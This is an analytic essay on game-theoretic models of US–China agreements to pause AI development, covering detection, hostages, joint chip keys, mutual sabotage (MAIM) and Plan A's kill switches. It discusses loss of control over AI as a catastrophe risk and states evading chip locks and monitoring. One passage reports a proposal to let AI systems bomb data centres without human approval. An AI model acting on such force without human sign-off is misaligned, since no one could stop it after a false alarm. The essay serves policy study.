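Detection deters nobody if, as in chicken, the injured side would rather wait than restart. Gan works out what it takes for R to exceed S, so that the threat is believable. A country that restarts recovers its share of control but pays for development and makes a catastrophe more likely. In his example:

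- Half of the control is worth 2, and the chance of surviving the race to enjoy it is 60 percent, so restarting recovers 1.2.
- Development costs 0.6 more than waiting. The risk of catastrophe also rises from 20 to 40 percent, which costs a further 0.2 because survival is worth 1. Restarting therefore costs 0.8.

Restarting pays, since 1.2 is more than 0.8, and the difference of 0.4 is R − S.

The threat to race fails if a race is dangerous enough. With the other numbers unchanged, a country would rather wait once the risk of catastrophe in a race passes 53 percent. In the more detailed scenario that Gan simulates, racing from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent risk, so the leader would prefer to stay behind rather than race, and no amount of monitoring could deter its rival. The threat becomes believable after about six months of the pause, because by then safety research has made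 a race easier to survive.

When a race is dangerous enough that both sides have good reason to avoid it, it is harder for either to threaten credibly to restart it if the other defects. Making it easier to restart helps, but inspectors cannot make either side willing to do so.

### An experiment on reaction time

The strongest direct evidence that fast answers support cooperation comes from *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012). Students played in anonymous pairs for periods of 60 seconds. Each player could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, saw the other's current choice on screen, and earned money continuously. Players got new partners after each period, and a session had at least 32 periods.

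In comparison sessions, Friedman and Oprea slowed how quickly players could react to each other. Some periods were divided into eight subperiods, and players learned the other's choice only at the end of each. Other periods were one-shot, so players learned it only at the end of the period. The stakes and the total time stayed the same.

The table gives the median share of time both players cooperated after the first 12 periods. C was 10 points and S was 0 in every version.

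| Breakout payoff (T) | Race payoff (R) | Continuous play | Eight subperiods | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| All versions | | 89% | 25% | 0% |

The payoffs mattered a great deal when players had to wait an eighth of the period before reacting, but very little when they could react at once. On the same scale, Gan's payoffs would be about 13.7 for T and 2.1 for R, close to the easiest version.

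In continuous play, the typical player answered a defection in about 0.6 seconds, so defecting nearly always gained less than one cent. Punishment was also brief. When someone defected before the last ten seconds, the defector went back to cooperating unprompted in 82 percent of cases, and the partner usually followed. Few pairs behaved as grim trigger requires, with cooperation ending for good after the first defection.

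Standard theory predicts no cooperation here at all. Everyone knew when the period would end, so each player had a reason to defect just before the other did, and by the same logic just before that. Cooperation did collapse, but only in the last few seconds. Friedman and Oprea explain this by comparing two mistakes. A player who defects much too early loses the benefits of cooperation for most of the period. A player who waits too long loses at most

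[(T − C) + (R − S)] × reaction time,

which is the sum of the two motives for defecting, multiplied by the time they have to operate. In the version with T = 18 and R = 4, this comes to about 0.6 cents in continuous play and 7.5 cents with eight subperiods. If players do not bother about losses of less than a cent, they can go on cooperating almost to the end.

Friedman and Oprea tested this explanation in new sessions that divided the period into 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 or 60 subperiods. Cooperation never got started with two or four subperiods. With more subperiods, it rose almost in a straight line as the reaction time shortened, and with one-second subperiods it came close to the level of continuous play.

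Later work suggests that speed alone is not enough. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) also used continuous play, but its games ended at random, after 60 seconds on average. Pairs cooperated 57 percent of the time on average and groups of nine only 13 percent, although the basic threshold for δ was the same for every group size. Part of the shortfall for pairs may come from the random ending, since an earlier experiment the paper cites found more cooperation when players knew when the game would end. Cooperation also fell sharply when players could choose how much to defect. This is discouraging for agreements that limit computing power, because a state can exceed a limit by a little or a lot.

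### When the breakout is decisive

The students could undo every move. A betrayed player typically lost less than a cent, switched, and was back on equal terms within a second. In a decisive breakout, the loser cannot get back to R once the response window has closed, so whether an answer is fast enough depends on the length of that window. A six-month reaction time could be excellent if the window is five years but useless if it is five months. Friedman and Oprea listed delays in switching, and choices that lock a player in for a time, among the conditions still to test.

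Their players also saw every defection as it happened. Governments that can hide a programme from each other are closer to their one-shot players, who learned the other's choice too late to respond and almost never cooperated. Inspection can move such rivals towards continuous play, but only to the extent that it finds hidden programmes.

The small stakes also matter because people may ignore a possible gain of less than a cent, whereas a government might not ignore even a small chance of permanent control.

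Patience may also stop helping. Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work*, modelled two countries that arm themselves and divide a resource in every period. If neither can eliminate the other, they can live in peace without weapons as long as δ is at least 2/3. They then added occasional opportunities for the winner of a war to pay a fixed cost and eliminate its rival permanently. Elimination has a cost now and a return in every later period, so it appeals most to countries that care about the future.

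Suppose that war destroys a fifth of one period's resource. If eliminating a rival takes five periods' worth of the resource, unarmed peace is possible only when δ is between 0.67 and 0.81, and more patient countries fight as soon as they get the opportunity. If it takes only two periods' worth, unarmed peace is impossible at any level of patience until one side has eliminated the other. If a defeated country can recover, Caro-Burnett and colleagues find that periods of cooperation and war can alternate indefinitely.

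## Why a shared danger may make defection unattractive

Quick detection deters defection by letting the rival respond, but the danger of the technology itself may deter defection even if nobody responds. If a race could end in a great war, or in an AI system that nobody can control, the side that starts it may be destroyed along with its rival. Going fast is then "not clearly good, even selfishly" (Grace 2026, *AI as a Trojan horse race*). This argument holds only if defecting adds to the danger.

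### How likely a defector must be to win

Aarne and Petrie reduce the argument to one inequality. Two blocs have agreed to limit AI development, and each can comply or secretly cheat. Once one side discovers that the other has cheated, it abandons the agreement too, and an unrestricted race follows. Whether cheating pays depends on four quantities:

- U(C) is the value of the agreement to a side when both keep it. Aarne and Petrie set it to 1.
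- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, as a multiple of U(C).
- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as loss of control over AI, a destructive war or catastrophic misuse. A catastrophe is worth 0.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the side that defects first wins the race. It is close to 0.5 if the other side finds out at once, and it rises with the head start.

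Losing the race is also worth 0, so a defector gets something only if it wins and no catastrophe occurs. The agreement is stable if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

In the paper's example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 0.1. Multiplying the 0.9 chance of avoiding catastrophe by 1.5 gives 1.35, so the agreement holds as long as a side's chance of winning if it defects, P(W|D), is below 1/1.35, or about 0.74. A side would have to think itself about three times as likely to win as to lose before defecting made sense.

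Both inputs are judgements. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount would put U(W) between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would put it near 1. The 10 percent comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 percent. Aarne and Petrie chose a higher figure because the respondents were allowing for the possibility that states would coordinate, and because they probably left out smaller catastrophes.

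The table gives the highest chance of winning at which the agreement still holds.

| Value of winning, U(W) | Catastrophe 1 in 10 | Catastrophe 1 in 3 | Catastrophe 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 100% | Holds at any chance |
| 2 | 56% | 75% | 100% |
| 4 | 28% | 38% | 50% |

A defector has about an even chance of winning even if it is detected immediately. If an agreement holds only when that chance is under some limit below 50 percent, it fails however good the inspectors are. If winning is worth four times as much as the agreement, a one-in-three chance of catastrophe isn't enough to deter defection.

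With enough danger, defection doesn't pay even for a side that is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie place this point at P(doom) > 1/U(W), which is a mistake. Setting P(W|D) to 1 in their inequality gives U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, and therefore

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W).

For a prize of 1.5, the threshold is 33 percent, not 67 percent. The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2. For larger prizes, the error makes agreements look safer than they are. If winning is worth 4, the published formula puts the threshold at 25 percent, but the true threshold is 75 percent. At a danger of 25 percent, a defector with an even chance of winning expects 4 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.5, against 1 from complying. The error does not affect the example with the limit of 0.74.

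The corrected threshold equals the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a catastrophe. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a LessWrong post, describes the same trade-off. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is enough to stop a side from building the technology alone. The post replies to Hunter Ash, who argued that the chance would have to be well above 50 percent to deter a side. Ash's figure would be right only for a side that thought it would gain more from winning than it would lose from a catastrophe.

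The inequality also applies to the decision to join an agreement. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from staying out, slightly more than the agreement offers. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could close this gap with concessions.

The paper acknowledges that its model overstates stability by treating the danger as fixed. A defector with a large lead could give up part of it to work more carefully, so the danger would be lowest for the side most likely to win.

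### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Some people argue that the United States must build superintelligence first because it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) agree that it would, but argue that this advantage makes racing self-defeating. They describe three dangers that the winner would have to survive, one after another.

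The first danger is war, because a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. A rival that could steal the research might not need to attack, but the theft would erase the leader's advantage. The second danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat any army would be a mortal threat to its own builder if it escaped control, and a decisive lead is most likely when AI improves too fast for safety methods to keep up. The third is that whoever controlled the system would hold overwhelming power at home, which could end the liberal democracy that the project was supposed to defend.

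Katzke and Futerman don't estimate the probabilities of these three dangers. If each independently had a 20 percent chance of ruining the project, the winner would have only a 51 percent chance of avoiding all three.

They conclude that the rivals are in a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their table gives 2 to a side that holds back alone and 0 to one that defects alone, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did. Their text describes the reverse, so the 2 and the 0 appear to be swapped in the table. With the two values corrected, a side should keep the agreement if it sees at least an 11 percent chance that the other will. This is why they think inspection would not need to be close to perfect. The threshold is low because they assume that mutual restraint is much better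 than any other outcome.

Another of their examples shows why danger alone may not produce restraint. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of a catastrophic loss of control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. To change that decision, an agreement would have to bring the chance of China building it below 10 percent.

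Researchers at RAND have derived the switch from one game to the other more formally. In the model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries each choose a cautious or an accelerated programme. The first to develop AGI gets a larger prize than the second. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, for the added risk of catastrophe. A cautious country has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first against an accelerating one. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

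(0.5 − x) × (first prize − second prize) > c,

and in a stag hunt if the left side is smaller than c. Suppose the prizes are 10 and 4 and x is 0.2. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50 to 80 percent, which is worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. Any shared cost above 1.8 makes mutual caution an equilibrium, though mutual acceleration remains one too.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries invest over many rounds, with a fixed chance in each round that AGI arrives. The countries bear the shared cost only when AGI arrives, but they earn returns from ordinary AI progress until then. If each country must choose one strategy for the whole game, those returns can outweigh the danger. For example, if AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving in each round, an average of 19 rounds pass before it does. A country that earns an extra 0.1 per round by accelerating alone gains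 1.9 in that time, and the shared cost has to exceed 3.7 to deter it.

If countries can react to each other, each can also keep the other cautious by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. This can work when AGI is probably far off and mutual caution brings better returns in the meantime than mutual acceleration. In all these versions, however, a country wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to, so Abraham and colleagues consider verification essential even when the danger is great.

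Repetition has the opposite effect in another RAND model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single game between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most growth but both sides choose sabotage. The rivalry gets worse when Root adds repeated play, destabilising new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike. Conditions for cooperation may appear only when Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time.

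### Slowing down to the pace of safety

These models treat racing as a single decision that sets the level of danger. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead let two firms change speed at any moment. They wrote the model for profit-maximising firms but think it may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Each firm chooses a speed from zero (a pause) to one (the fastest possible). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or in society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed, g, between zero and one. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. If it goes above, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits, and the risk persists during a pause until the threshold catches up. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

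Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns, racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, firms that are level with each other and with the safety threshold advance together at speed g. If one firm is behind, it goes at full speed, and the leader may slow down or pause to let it catch up. If the firms are level with each other but above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. But if safety is too far behind for the wait to be worthwhile, they race, so an attempt at restraint can come too late.

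Which pattern survives depends on how the risk of disaster compares with two cutoffs. In one of the paper's examples, scaled to years, racing raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 20 percent a year and reduces its rival's at 10 percent. Safety advances at half the speed of a racing firm, and the firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year. Assume also that the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold.

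- **Below 5 percent a year, only racing survives.** Racing together makes profits grow 5 percentage points a year faster than pacing together, which more than compensates for the risk.
- **Between 5 and 10 percent, both patterns are equilibria.** Both firms would do better by pacing, but neither gains by slowing down against a rival that always races.
- **Above 10 percent, pacing survives and racing does not.** A leader would rather slow down for a while than stay above the threshold, even against a rival that never slows.

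At a risk of 7 percent, pacing is worth 4.0 years of current profit to each firm and racing is worth 3.7, yet each firm will still race if it expects the other to. In the middle range of risk, the choice therefore resembles a stag hunt. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all make pacing more attractive.

Firms can also develop models internally before releasing them, which Fudenberg and Koh represent as a fixed delay between reaching a capability and deploying it. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead during the delay, and its rival can't respond until the first of the faster models is released. If both then race, the rival never closes the gap. This outcome is harsher for the rival than in Gan's model, where discovering the defection in time puts the two sides back on equal terms.

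Their Proposition 4 states how long the delay can be before restraint fails. In the low-risk range, restraint fails however short the delay is. In the middle range, pacing is an equilibrium only if the delay is no longer than L*, the delay at which cheating and pacing are worth the same. With the numbers above, the limits are as follows.

| Risk of disaster above the threshold | Longest hidden lead that pacing can survive |
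|---|---|
| 5% a year | None |
| 6% a year | 0.9 years |
| 7% a year | 2.0 years |
| 8% a year | 3.5 years |
| 9% a year | 6.1 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any length |

Danger can therefore make up for slow detection. At 6 percent, the firms have to discover cheating within about ten months, whereas at 9 percent they can wait six years. Fudenberg and Koh recommend committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator inside the firm, because this shortens the delay. (In another paper, *Racing to Ruin*, they study firms that cannot resume once they have stopped.)

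The result for high risk does not depend on punishment. Each firm keeps to the safe pace even after it learns that the other has cheated, yet cheating does not pay because the cheater bears the danger it creates. But the firms' profits grow gradually with capability, and a prize that the winner collects all at once could tempt a firm to accept more risk.

### Rivals who disagree about the danger

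A shared danger deters a government from defecting only if that government thinks the danger is likely enough. Suppose winning is worth 2 in Aarne and Petrie's model and a defector has a 70 percent chance of winning. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 40 percent expects 2 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.84 from cheating, so it complies. One that puts it at 10 percent expects 1.26 and cheats. Because the agreement depends on the less worried side's estimate, it fails even though the average estimate, 25 percent, might alarm both publics.

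Specialists disagree about both the size and the source of the danger. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage warns that rapid development encourages developers to cut corners and could lead to accidents, misuse or war. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, in which states may misjudge each other. A government that accepted Kreps's view could conclude that going faster is safer. Fearon, also a contributor, expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI and worries more about the spread of weapons of mass destruction and damage to social cohesion.

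Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the danger in the same way, and list this among the limits of their model. Governments cannot easily check each other's beliefs, and a state that planned to cheat would have a reason to exaggerate its fears.

Acknowledging a shared danger may not be enough to stop rivals from racing. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that the United States and China are accelerating investment in AI although both acknowledge that it could cause a global catastrophe. Standard investment theory predicts that such uncertainty would make them wait. Tan explains their behaviour as a game of preemption. Alternatively, they may acknowledge the danger in public but consider it small.

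Safety research can change these estimates in ways that help or harm an agreement. In Aarne and Petrie's model, cheating becomes more attractive if safety research makes a race less likely to end in catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress supports restraint because firms that keep to the safe pace can advance more quickly, so they give up less by not racing.

### Danger can leave a defection unanswered

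Threatening to join a dangerous race is also a poor deterrent, because the injured side may prefer to be left behind. Gan's condition for a believable response accounts for this problem, but Aarne and Petrie's model does not show it because the model assumes that losing is as bad as catastrophe. A side that expects a payoff of 0 from being left behind has nothing to lose by racing, however dangerous the race is.

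Suppose instead that losing to a human rival is worth 0.5, winning is worth 1.5, and the first defector has a 70 percent chance of winning. If the injured side stays out, it loses for certain, and the defector racing alone has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Staying out is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the injured side races too, its average outcome without a catastrophe is worth 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.8. It therefore races only if the chance of catastrophe in a two-sided race is below 44 percent. If losing were worth 0, it would race at any chance of catastrophe below 100 percent.

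Aarne and Petrie treat losing to a rival as no better than being destroyed by AI, but they concede that states would probably rather be conquered by humans. This preference makes defection more tempting, because a defector that loses the race still keeps something. In their main example, valuing a loss at 0.5 lowers the chance of winning at which defection becomes worthwhile from 74 to 61 percent. That calculation still assumes that the other side responds to the defection. Katzke and Futerman also treat being at a rival's mercy as no better than extinction.

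Whether the problem arises depends on how much danger the second racer adds. The next table uses Gan's values for survival, control and costs. It shows the probability of catastrophe from one side racing alone above which each choice is no longer worthwhile.

| Danger if both sides race | Breaking out stops paying above | Answering stops paying above |
|---|---|---|
| The same as if one races | 34% | 70% |
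| Each side adds a separate, equal chance | 34% | 36% |
| Twice as high as if one races | 34% | 28% |

In the first two cases, rising danger makes breaking out unattractive before it makes answering a breakout unattractive. In the last case, which matches the ratio in Gan's own example, the order is reversed. Between 28 and 34 percent, a side still gains by breaking out of the agreement, but its rival does better not to answer. At 30 percent, the payoffs are T = 2.7, C = 2.5, S = 0.5 and R = 0.4, so the rivals are playing chicken. Above 34 percent, both sides do best to keep the agreement whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a similar point in its author's reply to a comment, which says that pausing could become the only equilibrium if even the loser's AI could cause a catastrophe.

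Abraham and colleagues say the game of chicken is unrealistic for AGI. In their model, one country accelerating already creates the full shared danger, so the other adds none by joining in. They mention changing this assumption as a possible extension. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger also depends only on the more advanced firm. When the risk above the threshold is constant, the threat to race stops working exactly where pacing would hold without it.

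The gap in the last row is narrow if both rivals agree about the danger, but disagreement widens it. Suppose side A puts the risk at 20 percent if one side races and 40 percent if both do, while side B puts it at 40 and 80 percent. B's fear makes it a reliable partner, but it also means that B would not race in response if A broke out, because B expects 0.4 from being left behind and −0.2 from a race. If A knows this, it can expect 3.2 from breaking out and 2.5 from complying.

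To deter A from defecting, B needs a response less dangerous than a race. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals to threaten to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. But Katzke and Futerman expect such attacks to be one way a race could turn into a war.

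## Designing joint control so that defecting first gains little

When rivals draw up their agreement, they can plan a response to defection that is safer than a race. They can also arrange their assets so that a side gains less by defecting. The general devices for this are hostages, assets within the rival's reach, keys that work only together, and shared facilities that neither side can profitably seize. Several recent proposals apply these devices to AI.

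### Hostages, joint keys and shared production

A hostage is something valuable that a side stands to lose if it breaks the agreement. In Gan's payoffs, a side gains 0.7 from a successful breakout, so losing a hostage worth more than that would cancel the gain. The effect also depends on what happens to the other side's hostage. Each hostage in the table is assumed to be worth 0.8 to its owner.

| After a breach | T | R | S | Best choice if the rival keeps the agreement | Best choice if the rival breaks it |
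|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are no hostages | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Break | Break |
| Only a side that broke the agreement loses its hostage | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Keep | Keep |
| Both sides lose their hostages | 2.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | Keep | Break |
| Each side keeps the other's hostage and can use it | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Break | Break |

A neutral keeper who returned the innocent side's hostage would make compliance the best choice whatever the rival did. If both sides lose their hostages, they are in a stag hunt, and either may still defect for fear that the other will. In the last row the hostages have no effect, because each side gains as much from the hostage it holds as it loses with its own. A hostage therefore works best when its owner values it highly and its holder would gain almost nothing by keeping it.

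Each rival can also keep its technology, including its data centres, where the other can seize or disable it. A defector that loses its data centres loses the means of breaking out, whereas one that loses only money or territory keeps its breakthrough. That loss lowers the payoff from defecting first (T) and raises the payoff to the side that is betrayed (S).

Joint keys are meant to prevent a breakout altogether. Neither side can run the technology alone, so a defector has to copy or bypass the other's key before it can collect the temptation payoff T. Aarne and Petrie describe a version for AI chips in which everything passes through two security processors, one made by each bloc. If their outputs differ, the device locks. Each processor blocks any hidden back door in the other, but the mechanism that compares them still needs a casing that both blocs trust, which might be achieved by putting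 one bloc's casing inside the other's.

Shared production makes seizing a facility less useful. In 1946, American planners had this in mind when they considered where to site atomic plants. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could deliberately spread the chip supply chain so that no state or bloc could make advanced chips alone. Even now, no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for them. This approach works slowly, however, because a defector can keep using the chips it already has.

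### Sabotage instead of a race

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrent that needs no shared keys. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), if a state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would respond with preventive sabotage, ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They modelled MAIM on mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each expects the other to retaliate. MAIM relies on AI projects being relatively easy to sabotage, so the important assets must already be within the rival's reach.

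A threat of sabotage can be believable even when a threat to race is not. In the earlier example of rivals who disagree about the danger, the more fearful side expected 0.4 from being left behind and −0.2 from a race. Suppose it values a restored pause at 2.5 and a war at 0, and sabotage is sure to stop the defector. Sabotage is then better for it than being left behind as long as the chance that sabotage leads to war is below 84 percent.

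But a mild response deters defection less. If sabotage only restores the pause, the defector loses what it spent on development and gets a payoff of 1.9 in Gan's numbers. It is deterred only if it sees at least a 54 percent chance of timely sabotage, compared with 32 percent when the response is a race. A risk of war would strengthen the deterrent, but war is one of the outcomes the rivals are trying to avoid.

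In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of a related plan, the blogger 1a3orn describes another weakness. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each nuclear power knows the other can detect one. No instrument gives a comparable signal that an AI project has become dangerous. Governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree, so a rival could doubt that those governments would ever act.

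### Plan A's mutual kill switches

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, would make the means of destruction part of the agreement. Gan used this plan as his example of a pause. The AI Futures Project recommends it and puts the chance that something like it will happen at 5 to 20 percent.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and move almost all existing ones to the audited data centres. They would also set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. The project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. It calculates that a secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

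Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, defended this reasoning in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). He argued that if a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, today's large projects could do it in months, so people who fear secret projects should worry even more about the current race. The estimate depends on AI progress continuing to need large data centres. Alexander accepts that rivals could no longer verify an agreement once ordinary academic hardware could train a dangerous system.

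An open breakout would be a greater threat because computing power would keep growing during the pause. The plan's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction," which would let each side destroy the capacity that the other had built since the agreement began. There are two methods:

- **Codes.** New American chips would work only while they received codes from China, and new Chinese chips would need codes from the United States.
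- **Location.** The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each could seize the other's sites. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy the chips first to keep them out of enemy hands.

He recommends using both methods because governments may suspect that someone could hack the codes. Seizing a remote site also seems less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres near Washington. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz calls the mechanism a version of MAIM and reports one reader's doubt that Canadian voters would host Chinese data centres, especially if the reason was that Canada was a soft target. Mowshowitz doesn't consider this an especially hard problem if the economics work out, and Kokotajlo is willing to use a different country.

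The threat's believability depends on D, the payoff each side would get after mutual destruction. With Gan's payoffs, the injured side will choose destruction only if D is above the 1.0 it would get by racing. To deter a breakout, D must also be below the 2.5 that a side gets by complying. If D is 1.5, a side is deterred when it believes there is at least a 41 percent chance that its rival will destroy its capacity in time. Kokotajlo wants destruction to be so damaging that no government would use it over a trade dispute, but still preferable to letting a rival take complete control.

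### The "dry tinder" objection

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) that growth in computing power during a pause could make a breakdown of the agreement far more dangerous than never pausing. He compares it to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. His calculation uses the AI Futures Project's estimates that computing power grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year until 2034 and by about 0.2 a year after that, and that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster.

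| Breakdown | Growth in computing power since 2030 | Increase in speed | Time for a year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2033 | 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 powers of ten, or about 100 times | 5² = 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | A further 0.7 + 6 × 0.2 = 1.9 powers of ten, or about 10,000 times in all | 5⁴ = 625 times | About 14 hours |

The figure for 2040 is probably too high, because some research steps, such as waiting for experimental results, take a fixed amount of time. But the calculation also leaves out the speed a defector could gain from new algorithms that regulators considered too dangerous to use. Companies would still publish these under Plan A, and a defector could adopt all of them at once.

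Faster progress shortens the response window. If Gan's 12-month window shrank to two weeks, inspectors would need about 0.8 findings per month to deter cheating, roughly 14 times as many as both sides would pay for in his example. Plan A would reduce this cost by having research data centres publish real-time activity logs. Faster progress also lowers the payoff from racing, because it leaves less time to prevent a catastrophe. Davidson considers this a small loss for people who already believe a race would almost certainly end in disaster. It matters much more to people who would otherwise expect slow progress and a 10 percent risk of extinction.

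One proposal is for the injured side to destroy the defector's data centres if the agreement fails. Davidson doubts that it could do so in time. A defector could tamper with the monitoring, copy its models and algorithms to another location, and send troops to defend its data centres. He suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own sites. A third AI power would make this harder. For example, if Europe placed some data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach, neither rival could destroy all of Europe's capacity alone.

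Davidson worries most that the injured side would choose not to act. Fear of retaliation stops nuclear rivals from attacking each other, but under Plan A it could also stop the injured side from punishing a defector. The injured side would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, since otherwise the defector could quickly rebuild. In practice, this would mean losing most of the physical economy.

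China would have a further reason to hold back. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing power and China has 20 percent. Each also has a protected reserve based on the shares before the agreement, which were 80 percent and 8 percent. If each side destroyed the other's unprotected computing power, only the reserves would remain, and the American advantage would grow from about 2:1 to 10:1.

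As the pause continued, D would fall because economies would depend more on AI, and R would fall because a race would become more dangerous. The injured side has reason to carry out the threat only while D remains above both R and S. Kokotajlo in effect replied to 80,000 Hours that D would be higher when it mattered most, because a government that expected to lose all its power would accept enormous economic damage to prevent it. He concedes that rivals might be "too chicken" to act if they thought an American attempt to build superintelligence would probably be safe. He still prefers that outcome to the present race, because everyone would have had years to examine the evidence. But the rivals could be wrong about the risk, and he names bad decisions by regulators as his main concern.

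Davidson would instead ban new data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. If such an agreement failed, the rivals would need time to build more computing capacity. Kokotajlo considers this a reasonable variant but prefers growth in hardware, since governments can destroy data centres but cannot uninvent algorithms. More computing power would also let developers use safer methods that were ten times less efficient. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer. He would begin with slow software progress because governments could allow more data centres later but would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones.

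He also suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but no one could stop the response to a false alarm.

### Decisions short of destruction

Destruction is too drastic for most disputes, and 1a3orn argues that Plan A contains no procedure for settling them. In the plan's scenario for 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that can learn while in use. Chinese regulators consider the work safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

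International agreements normally limit this kind of bargaining. 1a3orn gives the example of the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement procedure, which is supposed to produce different results from a contest of strength. Without a similar procedure, governments might refuse to make their economies vulnerable to a rival. But a rule that suited the United States would probably not suit China, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

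One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He argued that openness and the capacity for mutual destruction would still improve on the present situation, even if governments had to settle disputes case by case. This may be true once an agreement exists, but the lack of a procedure makes an agreement harder to reach and leaves the rivals to argue over what counts as a defection when each can cripple the other.

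### Rules built into chips, compared with inspection

Aarne and Petrie's design for AI chips includes a decision procedure. The chips would enforce a set of rules, for example by refusing to train a model above a certain size unless it had passed safety checks. They would accept new rules only if every member of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, had signed them digitally. Each set of rules would expire after, for example, three months, and the chips would lock if nothing replaced it. A majority of approvers could extend the old rules, so one state could not shut down the whole industry by refusing to sign.

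If every approver must sign, the one most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be. Voting would avoid this, but a coalition could then use the rules to slow down one country's chips. If a change needed 10 of 15 votes, a state would need six votes of its own to block it. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on that much power. They also doubt that a chip could detect every dangerous computation, since the danger often depends on what people do with the result.

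Aarne and Petrie conclude that inspection would probably be more stable than enforced rules on what the chips can run. Under inspection alone, the chips could run anything, so if inspectors discovered a breach, the injured side could drop its own limits immediately and the defector would gain only a small lead. Enforced rules seem safer because a state could not abandon them overnight, but neither could the injured side.

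Enforced rules could give a secret defector a much larger lead. A state might spend years looking for a way around the locks on its chips and then unlock them all at once. The rival would find out while its own chips were still locked, and would need time to unlock them.

Suppose a defector has a 55 percent chance of winning the race under inspection and a 90 percent chance if it finds a way around enforced rules. With the values in Aarne and Petrie's main example, defecting is worth 0.74 in the first case and 1.22 in the second, compared with 1 for complying. If failed attempts stay secret and take few resources, even a small chance of success makes looking for a flaw worthwhile. If the rival always detects a failed attempt and starts an even race, a state needs about a 60 percent chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile.

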